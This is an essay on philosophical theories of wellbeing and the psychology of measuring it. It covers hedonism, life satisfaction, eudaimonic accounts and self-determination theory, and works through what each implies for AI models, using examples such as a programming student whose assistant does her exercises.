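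Sometimes the choice of method changes the answer. *Just how miserable is work?*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), compared feelings at work with feelings elsewhere. In studies that asked people how they felt at the time, pleasant feeling was about as strong at work, or slightly stronger. In day reconstruction studies, it was a third of a standard deviation weaker at work. The difference between methods was statistically significant only when the researchers left out an outlying study, so it may not hold up. If it does, perhaps people who reconstruct a working day rely partly on what they believe about work.

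Neubauer and colleagues note that asking people frequently how they feel may interrupt their routines and lead to careless answers, so a mismatch between what people report in the moment and what they remember later does not prove that the memory is wrong.

Hedonists also rely on assumptions that ordinary reliability checks cannot confirm. The sum in the table is meaningful only if two hours at +1 are worth exactly as much as one hour at +2, and if the woman's zero is the point at which an experience is neither good nor bad for her. Comparing her with someone else also requires that they both use the scale in the same way. These assumptions are made for convenience, so a cautious user of the results would rely only on large differences.

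### Getting used to things

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of people's feelings to drift back towards their earlier level after a change in circumstances. Someone who moves to a house by the sea may be thrilled for a month and then hardly notice the view. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study by the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues, which found that 22 lottery winners were not reliably happier than 22 people who had not won. The study also included 29 people paralysed in accidents, who were less happy than the comparison group, though not as miserable as one might expect.

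The study is small, and it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people from before their win or accident. It doesn't show that everyone returns to a fixed level of happiness, and the accident victims are evidence against that. A winner's feelings may also change while her ratings stay the same, because after getting used to luxury she may give a three to an evening she would previously have given a four.

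Because people adapt to changes, their mood in the first week after a change is a poor guide to how they will feel over the following year. An assistant helping someone choose between a larger house and a shorter commute should therefore ask what an ordinary weekday would be like with each.

If someone adapts completely to a loss, hedonists must say that the loss no longer harms him. On their view, a man who no longer misses his old friends is as well off as he would be with friends, provided he would be equally happy either way. Critics will say that he has merely stopped noticing what he lacks. Hedonists can count the pleasure he missed before he adapted and any pleasure that friends would bring him now, but they cannot count the lack of friends as a harm in itself.

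### Mood after a conversation

The easiest time to ask about a user's mood is just after a conversation with an assistant, as some chatbot trials have done. Asking whenever a chat ends is event-based sampling, which Cobb and Gross distinguish from time-based sampling in *Assessing Users' Momentary Experience with the Experience Sampling Method*. It may be a fair way to learn how chats feel, but it misses how the user feels during the rest of the day, including while dealing with the results of the advice.

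Those few minutes are also unusual. A woman who has dreaded writing to her landlord for a week will feel relieved when she sees a finished letter. Her relief is a real pleasure, and hedonists count it, but it may be gone by supper, and it is strong partly because the week was so bad. If a researcher asks how she feels, she may also add a point or two to her rating out of politeness, because she can guess that the people who invited her to try a chatbot hope she will feel better.

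Good advice can also feel bad at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visit to the dentist, where a person weighs pain now against the risk of more pain later. Measuring the patient's mood only during the visit would miss the later benefit. Similarly, an assistant that tells a man his business plan will lose money may upset him for an afternoon but spare him two years of worry.

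A hedonist who wanted better evidence would randomly assign people to use the assistant or not, then ask both groups at random moments over several months how they feel. Most of the time, people would be asked when they weren't using the assistant.

### The student's evening and her year

Considering only a single evening, a hedonist would clearly approve of the programming student's use of the assistant. She might otherwise spend two hours on her exercises at −1. Instead, she spends them with her friends at +1, a gain of four points on the scale used above. For the hedonist, her inability to write a loop is bad for her that evening only if it bothers her.

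Over a hundred evenings she would gain 400 points if the exercises stayed equally unpleasant, but they probably wouldn't. If she would have come to enjoy them as much as her free time after twenty evenings of doing them herself, she would gain only 80 points from the assistant's help. The hedonist also subtracts any later unpleasantness. One week of panic before a practical examination, with 112 waking hours at −3 instead of +1, would lower her total by 448 points. She would also miss any pleasure she might have taken in writing programs that work.

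These figures are invented, but the verdict depends on figures like them. If she has to program without help later in the year, the arrangement is probably bad for her, even though it made every evening more pleasant. If she can pass without learning, never worries about it and enjoys her free time, hedonism implies that the arrangement is good for her. An assistant that accepted this view would try to make the first twenty evenings less unpleasant, perhaps with shorter exercises and quick hints, and would finish the work for her on a night when she was too miserable to learn anything.

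## Being satisfied with one's life

On a life-satisfaction theory, a person's wellbeing depends on her overall judgement of her life, not on how she feels from hour to hour. A painter who is often miserable but wholeheartedly affirms her life is therefore doing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes two attractions of life satisfaction. A judgement of a whole life can take account of its shape, so that a happy ending counts for more than a happy middle. It also reflects the person's own priorities, so nobody else decides what should matter to her.

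The life-satisfaction theory sounds like the version of the desire theory that gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole. If a person judges her life by comparing it with the life she wants, the two theories may be nearly the same. The main difference is that, on the simplest life-satisfaction theory, she only has to think she has the life she wants, even if she is mistaken.

A weaker view is that a person's judgement of her life is the best evidence of how well it is going, but does not make it go well. The difference matters when her judgement is mistaken.

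### The contented poet

Consider again the man whose assistant praises his bad poems every night. Suppose he is satisfied with his life mainly because he believes he is a gifted poet. The simplest theory implies that he is doing well.

L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) avoids this problem by tying welfare closely to life satisfaction but requiring that the satisfaction be informed and autonomous. A person's satisfaction is informed if it would survive learning the facts that matter to them, and autonomous if they judge their life by their own standards rather than ones produced by manipulation. If the poet mostly enjoys finding rhymes and wouldn't mind a bad review, his satisfaction is still informed despite the flattery, but if the truth would devastate him, his life is not going as well as he thinks.

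The autonomy requirement is also meant to deal with adaptive preferences, such as those of the woman whose firm turned her down for promotion five times. But it is hard to say exactly when someone's standards are not her own, because everyone gets some of theirs from parents, teachers and employers.

*Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* raises a more general difficulty. A theorist like Sumner has to separate flawed attitudes from sound ones, which is hard to do while leaving the person the final authority on his own life. Sumner can answer that the test is what the poet himself would say if he knew. But the poet might despair on the day he found out and be glad a year later that he had written the poems. Sumner would need to specify which of these judgements counts.

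Sumner's conditions would still give an assistant clear guidance in most cases. It should not raise people's satisfaction by misleading them, and it should help them judge their lives by their own standards. But a survey can't show whether either condition is met. For example, the deceived poet and a good one may give their lives the same score.

### The dissatisfied cellist

A cellist might have a post in a famous orchestra, a happy marriage and good health, yet have rated her life four out of ten for twenty years because she never became a soloist. Sumner's conditions give no clear reason to discount her rating, because she is neither misinformed nor obviously under anyone's influence.

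The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that such judgements are partly arbitrary, even from the person's own point of view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives two reasons. First, people value many things that they cannot easily add up, so they might reasonably rate the same mixture of successes and failures a four or a seven. Second, they must decide how good a life has to be to count as satisfactory, and their values may not settle this. The cellist could reasonably require a nine, while someone with the same values might be content with a two.

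How satisfied a person is with her life may depend on her perspective at the time. She might be very satisfied after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, without being mistaken on either day. A man with cancer may become more satisfied with his life than he was before the diagnosis because he now cares more about gratitude and fortitude, yet still believe he is worse off.

A defender of the theory can consistently reply that the cellist sets the standard, but this makes wellbeing too easy to obtain. She could raise her rating from four to ten tonight by deciding that orchestral players have the best lives, and an assistant could raise it by persuading her of this. She may be better off with a kinder standard, but the natural explanation is that she would enjoy her life more or finally appreciate what is good in it, and both explanations depend on something besides her judgement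 of her life.

The theory also seems to imply that nothing is good or bad for babies, because they cannot judge their lives as a whole. But a parent who asks an assistant about a baby's fever assumes that being ill is bad for the baby.

These objections are much less damaging to the weaker view that people's judgements are good evidence of how their lives are going. That view requires only that the judgements be right often enough, which researchers can test to some extent.

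### Two questionnaires

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, has five statements. One is "I am satisfied with my life", and others concern whether the respondent's life is close to her ideal and whether she would change anything if she could live it again. She rates her agreement with each from 1 to 7, so totals run from 5 to 35.

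The ladder question, from the psychologist Hadley Cantril, asks people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they are on now. This avoids part of Haybron's objection, because nobody has to decide what is good enough, but people still have to imagine the best life and assess their own. Many surveys instead ask people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, also from 0 to 10.

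Answers are fairly stable. In the 1985 study, students' scores two months apart had a correlation of 0.82, and a 1993 review by William Pavot and Diener reported 0.54 over four years. This is roughly what one would hope for, since most lives change little in two months but a good deal in four years. People's ratings of their own wellbeing also agree moderately well with ratings by friends and relatives. In 2009, Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack pooled studies comparing the two and found an average correlation of 0.42. A much higher figure would be surprising, since a friend sees only part of someone's life.

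The answers also change with events and help predict later ones, which they would not do if people answered at random. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed about 24,000 Germans for 15 years and reported in 2004 that life satisfaction fell when people lost their jobs and, on average, did not fully recover even after they found new ones. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* describes a study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years.

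### Dates, dimes and sunshine

Some psychologists have doubted that people have a settled opinion of their lives to report. According to the research blog Replication Index, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in 1999 that judgements of life satisfaction are unreliable and biased, and he preferred to measure feelings.

The most famous evidence came from changing the order of survey questions. In 1988, Fritz Strack and two colleagues asked students how happy they were with life in general and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.12) when the question about life came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the question about dates came first. The students seemed to judge their whole lives by whatever was on their minds. Other experiments suggested that sunny weather, or finding a dime on a photocopier, could noticeably raise people's satisfaction with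 life.

Later research did not reproduce effects of this size. Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled the studies of question order in 2005 and found that the order usually made little difference. Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the answers of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day they answered, and in 2013 reported no reliable connection. In 2017, Stevie Yap and colleagues published nine experiments on mood, mostly with much larger samples than the early ones, and found small or inconsistent effects.

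Question order can still affect how people rate their lives. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone showed in 2016 that Americans rated their lives lower when an interviewer had just asked them about politics. Researchers studying whether an assistant has improved people's lives should therefore ask about their lives before mentioning the assistant.

### Whether a seven is always a seven

Two people who both rate their satisfaction with life as seven may not be equally satisfied, just as two teachers may give different marks to essays they think equally good. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues asked about 3,350 people questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. Their ratings differed substantially, in ways related to demographic characteristics. *Do Danes and Italians rate life satisfaction in the same way?*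 used a similar check, asking older people in ten European countries to rate the lives of imaginary people as well as their own. Differences in how they used the scale explained much of the difference in reported satisfaction between countries.

Some people rate their lives more strictly than others, but a trial can mostly deal with this by randomly assigning people to an assistant, which spreads strict and generous raters across the groups. Random assignment doesn't help if the experience itself changes how people use the scale. *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports* (Kaiser, 2021) found signs that unemployment and widowhood have this effect. An assistant might too, for example by describing so many attractive careers that a life the user once rated an eight now seems like a six.

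The steps on the scale may also be unequal. Suppose everyone in one group of users rates their life a six, while half of another group answer four and half answer nine. If the steps are equal, the second group is more satisfied, with an average of 6.5. But if the drop from six to four is twice as large as it looks, a four should count as a two, and the second group's average falls to 5.5, below the first group's.

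| | First group | Second group | More satisfied on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 6 | (4 + 9) / 2 = 6.5 | Second |
| A four stands for a two | 6 | (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5 | First |

Nobody has changed an answer, and both versions keep the answers in the same order. The survey alone cannot show which is right.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang think this undermines most comparisons of average happiness. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2014) shows that a reversal is possible even when one group's answers look better throughout. In one example, 20% of group A are "very happy", 60% "pretty happy" and 20% "not too happy", while the figures for group B are 28%, 53% and 19%. But each answer covers a range of happiness, and group B's answers suggest that its members differ more from one another. If happiness follows a standard bell-shaped curve in each group, the least happy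 14% of group B are less happy than the least happy 14% of group A. If we stretch the bottom of the scale far enough, group A becomes happier on average. In the version published in 2019, Bond and Lang tested nine prominent areas of happiness research, and none met the conditions for ranking groups without extra assumptions.

One reply is that people's answers predict what they do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health predicted whether they moved, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital by the following year. In nine of 12 comparisons, the satisfaction rating alone predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts, including income and education,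 though often only slightly better. The chance of leaving also fell by a fairly similar amount with each extra point of satisfaction.

This is good evidence that the numbers carry information, but weaker evidence that the steps between them are equal, because the chance of leaving a job may not rise evenly with dissatisfaction. Bond and Lang had already pointed out that the spacing may depend on which outcome researchers use to set it. None of these questions was about life as a whole.

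Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested the spacing more directly. They had 1,127 people in Britain and the United States rate their lives from 0 to 10 and then place the eleven answers along a line to show how far apart they had meant them to be. On an index where 0 means equal steps and 1 means that a single step takes up the whole scale, the average was about 0.17, compared with about 0.3 for random placement, so the steps were only roughly equal. About 36% said they had wanted them exactly equal. However, *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, which draws on longer interviews with 100 British residents, reports that people rarely described their steps as equal and that many never used the top of the scale.

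To see how much this matters, Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. If any amount of restretching is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change direction, so that something apparently good for people looks bad for them. With no more restretching than people typically showed in the experiment, the figure is 25%, and it is close to zero among the papers' main results that were statistically significant. Comparisons of effect sizes, such as how much extra income would make up for being unemployed, were much more fragile.

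Bond and Lang are therefore right that we cannot tell which group is happier from the answers alone, but the extra assumptions we need are often reasonable. A large trial could give good evidence that an assistant raises people's life satisfaction. It would be much harder to show that the assistant does twice as much good as a pay rise.

### What a conversation can change

Life satisfaction is hard to change. Lucas found in 2007 that becoming disabled lowered it by only about 0.78 points on the 0-to-10 scale. Part of this result may reflect a change in how people use the scale, but a helpful conversation with an assistant about a landlord will surely have a smaller effect than a disability. Most people will give the same whole number before and after the conversation, so a trial would need a very large sample to detect the difference. A small trial that finds no change is therefore weak evidence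 that the assistant is useless.

If one conversation produces a large jump in life satisfaction, there is reason to be suspicious. For example, if the assistant asked the user to list everything she was grateful for, that might have helped her see her life more accurately, or it might only have lowered her standard for an hour.

The same insensitivity matters less over a year of regular use, and the question can capture effects that narrower ones miss. Suppose an assistant makes a man's evenings more pleasant and his work faster, but he gradually stops seeing his friends. Developers who measure his mood and output may never ask about his friends, but he can give them as much weight as he thinks they deserve when he judges his life as a whole. Developers could therefore use more sensitive measures to improve an assistant, then check after many months that people who had it were at least as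 satisfied with their lives as people who did not.

### Whether the student's satisfaction would survive

The programming student says her life is going well. On the simplest life-satisfaction theory, that is enough for it to be going well, and her finished exercises are good for her if they help keep her satisfied.

On Sumner's version, whether the arrangement is bad for her depends on whether she knows what it is doing to her. She reads correct code every evening and may well believe she could write it. If so, an assistant could suggest that she try writing one loop without help, and a few weeks later she could reconsider how her life is going. If she found that she couldn't write the loop and was no longer satisfied with her life, her earlier satisfaction was uninformed, and the arrangement is bad for her. If she was disappointed about programming but still thought her life was going well,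 this theory gives her no reason to stop.

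## Functioning well

According to the theories discussed so far, the programming student's inability to write a loop is bad for her only if it frustrates a desire, makes her feel bad or would make her less satisfied with her life. According to a eudaimonic account, a person's life goes well when she develops her capacities and uses them well. Being unable to do something worth doing can therefore make her life worse, even if she doesn't mind.

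### Aristotle's argument

Aristotle reached this view by asking what human beings characteristically do. Knives characteristically cut, so a good knife cuts well. He thought human beings characteristically reason, so the human good lies in reasoning well, which for him meant living by virtues such as courage and justice. He cared about activity, so in his view an unused talent does little for the person who has it. Ryff (2026), in *Eudaimonia as Personal Growth*, quotes his remark that we become just by doing just acts.

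The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the argument seems to confuse being a good example of a human being with having a life that is good for oneself. Sharpness makes a knife a good knife without benefiting the knife. Similarly, someone could admire a courageous woman and still think she would be better off rich and safe.

Aristotle's case doesn't depend only on this argument. Much of his *Nicomachean Ethics* describes virtuous and vicious people in detail, and readers may decide they would rather live as the virtuous ones do. That judgement is not a proof, but Nozick's experience machine relies on the same kind of judgement.

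### Lists, human nature and capabilities

Objective-list theorists name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, and need not claim that these have anything in common beyond being good for people. One can test a list by looking for goods it leaves out. For example, a list containing only friendship and pleasure is too short if a person would plainly be better off also understanding something of the world.

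Perfectionists, such as the philosopher Thomas Hurka, think that whatever is good for people is good because it perfects human nature. They would keep knowledge on a list of goods, since it develops our ability to reason, but would find it harder to keep the pleasure of a hot bath, which develops no ability. They might also add feats of strength or endurance that a list theorist had left out.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum doubts that we can work out what to value from human nature. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she points out that people may be born with a capacity for cruelty, but nobody thinks a child is stunted because she never developed it. Nor is a child stunted because she never learned to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head. A perfectionist can reply that reason is essential to human nature and cruelty is not, but it is hard to explain why without already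 assuming that reason is better.

Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; living with concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. The last includes political participation and the right to hold property, which many list theorists would leave out as only a means to other goods.

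Nussbaum also replaces good activities with the opportunity for them. A man who is fasting eats as little as a man who is starving, but he could eat. List theorists will object that a woman who could have friends but never makes any still lacks the good of friendship. Nussbaum accepts that capabilities would be pointless if nobody ever used them. But her list sets out the minimum that governments owe their citizens, not everything that makes a life good, and she wants adults to decide for themselves which opportunities to take. She makes an exception for children, whom she thinks governments may require to go to school, because adults need what they learn there.

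### Questionnaires about functioning

Psychologists have turned these ideas into questionnaires that take a few minutes, but they have not agreed on which questions to ask. According to *The Joyful Life*, researchers have measured eudaimonia in at least 45 different ways. The table compares four influential approaches.

| Approach | What it covers | A notable omission |
|---|---|---|
| Ryff's scales | Self-acceptance, personal growth, purpose in life, positive relations with others, autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings | Moral character |
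| Seligman's PERMA | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning, accomplishment | Physical health |
| Keyes's Mental Health Continuum | Pleasant feeling and life satisfaction, psychological functioning, social functioning | Physical health |
| VanderWeele's flourishing measure | Happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships, financial security | Learning and skill |

The psychologist Carol Ryff based her wellbeing questionnaire on earlier writers' descriptions of fully developed people. She described high and low scorers on each dimension, then wrote many statements. Her checks included whether each statement correlated more strongly with its own dimension than with the others. One statement about growth reads, "I am not interested in activities that will expand my horizons." Agreeing with it lowers the score, so someone who agrees with every statement cannot get a high score.

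The sociologist Corey Keyes combined Ryff's dimensions with questions about feelings and about a person's place in society. The short form of his questionnaire has 14 questions about the past month. People count as flourishing if they report at least one of three signs of feeling good, and at least six of eleven signs of functioning well, every day or almost every day. Someone who is cheerful but functions badly therefore does not count as flourishing.

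The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's measure has two questions on each of its six topics, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. For one question, they rate the statement "I understand my purpose in life." VanderWeele regards one of the topics, financial security, as a means to the other five, and a ten-question version leaves it out. Earlier measures mostly covered psychological wellbeing. According to *Longitudinal associations between domains of flourishing*, that focus leaves out virtue and physical health, which arguably belong in a complete account.

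All four approaches rely on what people report about themselves. Ryff is clear that her growth scale measures how far people see themselves as growing, and they may be wrong. For example, after a term of correct exercises, the programming student could sincerely agree that she is always learning. VanderWeele's measure asks people whether they always act to promote good, so a conceited bully may score higher than a modest nurse.

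Some of these answers are more likely to be accurate than others. A man who says he is content with his friendships is probably right. Whether his life has a purpose may depend partly on how he sees it. But whether he has learned any Spanish since last year does not depend on whether he thinks so, and a test would be better evidence.

In a long-running American survey, scores for personal growth fell more over 20 years than scores for any of Ryff's other dimensions, especially among older people and those who had never been to college. Participants may have been developing less, or they may have been developing much as before but noticing it less. The scale cannot distinguish these explanations. The scores do carry some information, because people with higher growth scores went on to lose less of their memory for events. But people whose memory is beginning to fail may notice that they are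 learning less, which could explain part of the connection.

Most of these instruments therefore measure how well people feel they function. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant helps people function well also needs evidence of what they can do.

### Who writes the list

The humanistic psychologist Abraham Maslow, one of Ryff's main sources, studied people he considered highly developed and looked for what they had in common. He chose them from his friends, his associates and historical figures, so they may well have shared his values. Gordon Allport, another of Ryff's sources, acknowledged that psychology alone could not define maturity, because any definition involves some ethical judgement.

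The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that every theory of wellbeing rests on such judgements. A hedonist has also written a list, with only one item. This seems right, so authors should defend each item instead of claiming to have discovered it. Nussbaum calls her own list a proposal. To defend including play, she points to women who do a day's paid work and then all the housework, and argues that play is part of a worthwhile life and not just a rest from the other parts.

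Accepting a list of goods also doesn't justify imposing them on people. Someone can believe that philosophy is better for people than television and still think it wrong to take away anyone's television.

### Goods that leave people cold

Suppose an assistant talks a retired postman into learning Italian. He learns it well, but he never wanted to, doesn't enjoy it and has no use for it. The view that knowledge is good for people regardless of their attitudes, which critics call elitist, implies that he is better off.

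Some philosophers accept a "resonance constraint", on which nothing makes a person better off unless she has a favourable attitude towards it, or would have one if she were informed and rational. On a hybrid theory, knowledge and friendship are good for a person only when she wants or enjoys them. Other theorists reply that a theory can be both élitist and true.

The hybrid theory is sensible in the postman's case, but less convincing in the case of the woman whose firm turned her down for promotion five times. If she no longer wants a more demanding job, the theory implies that getting one would not benefit her.

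Basic education raises a harder problem. Nussbaum observes that many people with severe cognitive disabilities could probably be satisfied without much schooling. The American court cases that opened public schools to them were based instead on dignity, which she thinks requires developing a child's mental abilities. Few of us would say that learning to communicate benefits such a child only if she enjoys the lessons.

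Enthusiasm may therefore matter more for optional skills, such as speaking Italian, than for abilities that most of a person's other choices depend on. If a user shows no interest in an optional skill, that is good evidence that learning it would benefit him little.

### Whether the lists belong to one culture

Most research on wellbeing comes from rich Western countries, and the lists may reflect their values. *The Fertility of a Concept* criticises the field's "individualistic drift", in which concern with one's own happiness crowds out concern for society's problems. VanderWeele's definition of flourishing includes the condition of a person's community, but he and his colleagues left it out of his twelve questions because people agree less about what makes a good community than about what is good for an individual.

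The best evidence comes from a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries, which *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes. Excluding the two questions about money, average scores ranged from 8.47 out of 10 in Indonesia to 5.93 in Japan. Mexico and the Philippines came just below Indonesia, and the United Kingdom was third from the bottom. We would expect a different order if the questions simply rewarded a rich Western way of life. People in richer countries also tended to report less meaning in their lives.

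The researchers warn against treating these averages as rankings, because translation may change what a question means and people in different countries may use the scale differently. But Japan's low scores do not seem to come only from a habit of choosing middling numbers, since Japan also scored low on yes-or-no questions.

The order of the countries also depends on which questions are included. India's average was higher than Sweden's without the money questions (7.43 against 7.04), but lower with them (6.87 against 7.10). In VanderWeele's total, less worry about the rent can cancel out the loss of a friend. Nussbaum would object to averaging at all, because she thinks that plenty of one capability cannot make up for the lack of another.

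*The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* (Zambelli, Tse and colleagues, 2025) examined how the twelve answers are related in each country. Across all the countries combined, 51 of the 66 possible pairs had a positive link after the researchers took the other ten answers into account, and none had a reliable negative one. The strength of the links varied by country. Life satisfaction and mental health were linked in most countries, for example, but had no reliable link in Kenya or South Africa. Interviews suggested that people in different countries understood the questions they discussed in broadly similar ways.

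These results suggest that the questions make sense in many places, but not that people there would have chosen them. A Kenyan farmer can say how satisfying his relationships are without thinking that satisfaction is the purpose of having relatives. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) describes a later survey that addressed this more directly by asking people how much they value the different parts of flourishing. Overall, 62% of the original participants took part in the study's second annual round, but only 24% did so in Hong Kong and 32% in Brazil, so researchers will need to be careful when comparing countries.

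An assistant with users in all these countries could reasonably treat health, friendship and purpose as probably good for people almost everywhere. It has much less reason to assume that their relative importance is the same everywhere, or that a man who puts his family's wishes before his own growth has made a mistake.

### Flourishing in writing about AI

Several recent authors want developers to aim at users' flourishing instead of their approval or time spent. *Eudaimonic HCI* (2026), a proposal for research on human–computer interaction, notes that a user in a long session may be happily absorbed or stuck. It recommends designing technology to support reflection, growth and purpose, and expects moments of insight to gradually increase users' sense of purpose. That is possible, but the proposal does not test it, and a person may repeatedly have insights about his drinking without drinking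 less.

The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* suggests guiding AI with imperfect measures such as PERMA, and it warns against mistaking the measure for wellbeing itself. It also says that human benefit must ultimately lie in people's lived experience. A eudaimonist would disagree, because someone who wrongly believes she has learned to program may feel as accomplished as someone who has, even though she can't program.

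VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) apply the idea in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*. They think that assistants should more often send people back to friends, teachers and family, and that companies should stop making most or all chatbots designed for companionship. They also argue that people cannot "outsource" reasoning, creativity or relationships without giving up part of their flourishing. The same underlying program might be useful for statistical analysis but harmful in a product made to solve students' homework.

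VanderWeele and Teubner's argument combines a philosophical claim with an empirical one. If reasoning is part of a good life, reasoning less is a loss in itself, but it takes experiments to find out whether people who use assistants do reason less, or reason worse. VanderWeele and Teubner present no new data and cite a single source for their statement that using AI can impair thinking. Yet they conclude that anyone unwilling to ask, each time they use AI, how to keep their mind from weakening may be better off without it. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, and they themselves call for randomised trials of several of their proposals. VanderWeele declares consulting fees from the technology company Gloo.

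The ban on outsourcing is also too broad. Planning a holiday takes reasoning, yet VanderWeele and Teubner count travel itineraries among the uses that are good or harmless. They are probably right, but then we need to decide which kinds of reasoning a person needs to do for herself. Nussbaum's point about whistling, that someone has to judge which abilities are worth having, applies here too.

### The loop she cannot write

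On most eudaimonic accounts, the arrangement is bad for the student in at least one respect, even if she is cheerful and satisfied, because the assistant does the reasoning that she hands in. If people become just by doing just acts, they presumably learn to program by writing programs themselves.

How bad this is for her depends on the account of wellbeing and on what she does with her evenings. An objective-list theorist would count the lost skill as bad for her but might count the hours with her friends as good for her. A perfectionist would value programming mainly as a way of developing her reason, so she may lose little if she spends the time she saves working hard at biology, but she loses a great deal if she has assistants do her biology too.

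Nussbaum's approach explains why the same reply can be harmless for a working programmer. He can write a loop and chooses not to, like the fasting man. The student doesn't have that choice tonight, but unlike the starving man, she could gain it within a few weeks. She is an adult, so Nussbaum's respect for choice would count against forcing her to learn. But an assistant trying to give her that choice would leave the loop for her to write, help when she got stuck and do the parts she had already mastered. Once she could write loops reliably, it could write them for her whenever she asked.

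## Having basic psychological needs met

Lists of goods such as Nussbaum's rest on arguments about what makes a life worth living. The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed a shorter list and hold that evidence should decide what belongs on it. According to their self-determination theory, people need autonomy, competence and relatedness, and do badly without them even if they don't want them.

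### What counts as a need

Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, would call a teenager's "need" for a new phone a desire. For them, a basic need has to meet five main conditions. It concerns the mind, so food and sleep don't count. Meeting it makes people do better, and frustrating it harms them. It belongs to human nature, so people don't have to learn it from their society. It is distinct from the other needs. It matters to everyone, whatever their culture, personality or wishes. Further conditions follow from these, for example that people should tend to seek out activities that meet the need.

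The distinctness condition excludes some popular candidates, such as self-esteem, which people often mention when they recall their most satisfying experiences. Vansteenkiste and colleagues treat self-esteem as a result of meeting the three needs because, they argue, people worry about their worth mainly when something has frustrated one of those needs.

Deci and Ryan identified autonomy and competence as basic needs partly by studying why people do things for their own sake. Relatedness became important when researchers asked how people come to value activities they don't enjoy. A boy is more likely to see the point of practising scales if he feels close to his teacher.

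### One request, six replies

Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly and by one's own values. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help with a speech for her sister's wedding. The assistant could support her autonomy by asking what she most wants to say about her sister and offering two possible openings. Telling her that a loving sister would never read from notes would frustrate her autonomy, because she might then memorize the speech out of guilt.

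Competence is the experience of doing things effectively and extending one's skills. An assistant might support her sense of competence by telling her that the story about the leaking tent is funny and suggesting that she cut the sentence that gives away the ending. It might frustrate that sense by replacing every line without explanation and saying that her draft would have bored the guests.

Relatedness is the experience of warmth and care, and of mattering to other people. The assistant could suggest that she ring her brother, who was also in the tent. If it instead told her that relatives never give honest opinions and that she should rehearse with it, she might feel more alone with her nerves.

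Autonomy is different from independence. Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, point out that people can willingly give up control. The woman acts autonomously if she hands over the whole speech because she hates writing and would rather spend the week with her sister. If she writes every word alone because her father insists on it, she is independent but not autonomous. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, cite several studies of teenagers in which acting willingly was more closely linked to wellbeing than making decisions alone.

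An assistant also doesn't support autonomy merely by obeying orders. The woman may demand a ninth rewrite at two in the morning because she is terrified of disappointing her mother. If the assistant complies, she controls the assistant but still feels driven by fear. It would support her autonomy better by asking whether she wants to stop for the night, and doing the rewrite if she says no.

### Why frustration is more than low satisfaction

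When a man eats lunch alone in a new office, his need for relatedness goes largely unmet there. If his colleagues fall silent whenever he sits down, they actively frustrate that need. Frustration is only one way a need can go unsatisfied. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) describe newer measures that also try to identify needs that are unfulfilled but not frustrated.

Frustrating a need seems to do harm beyond that of leaving it unsatisfied. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe research on athletes that linked frustration to burnout, disordered eating and bad moods, even after accounting for low satisfaction. Some people respond to frustration by defying whoever is pressuring them, while others pursue money or fame as a substitute. A developer who asks only about satisfaction may therefore not distinguish an assistant that does little for people's confidence from one that makes them feel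 like failures.

### A cause of wellbeing or a part of it

Vansteenkiste and colleagues call the needs psychological "nutrients". This suggests that satisfying them causes wellbeing but isn't part of it, just as vitamin C keeps people healthy but isn't part of what health is. But they also say that the needs are integral to the idea of a fully functioning person, which makes need satisfaction sound like a part of wellbeing. *The Associations Between Happiness Motives and Well-Being in China* (Lin and Chan, 2020) treats need satisfaction both as a mark of eudaimonic wellbeing and as a route by which people's motives lead to life satisfaction and a sense of meaning.

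Whether need satisfaction is a cause of wellbeing, a part of it, or the whole of it would affect what an assistant does. Suppose a man with a bad back used to enjoy working out complicated train journeys and now has an assistant plan them. If need satisfaction is only a cause of wellbeing, his lost sense of skill matters only if it leads to something else, such as less enjoyment, and a good novel on the train might make up for it completely. If it is a part of wellbeing, the loss is bad for him in itself, though easier journeys may still outweigh it. If it were the whole of wellbeing, his back pain would be bad for him only if it interfered with his needs, for example by keeping him from his friends, which is hard to believe.

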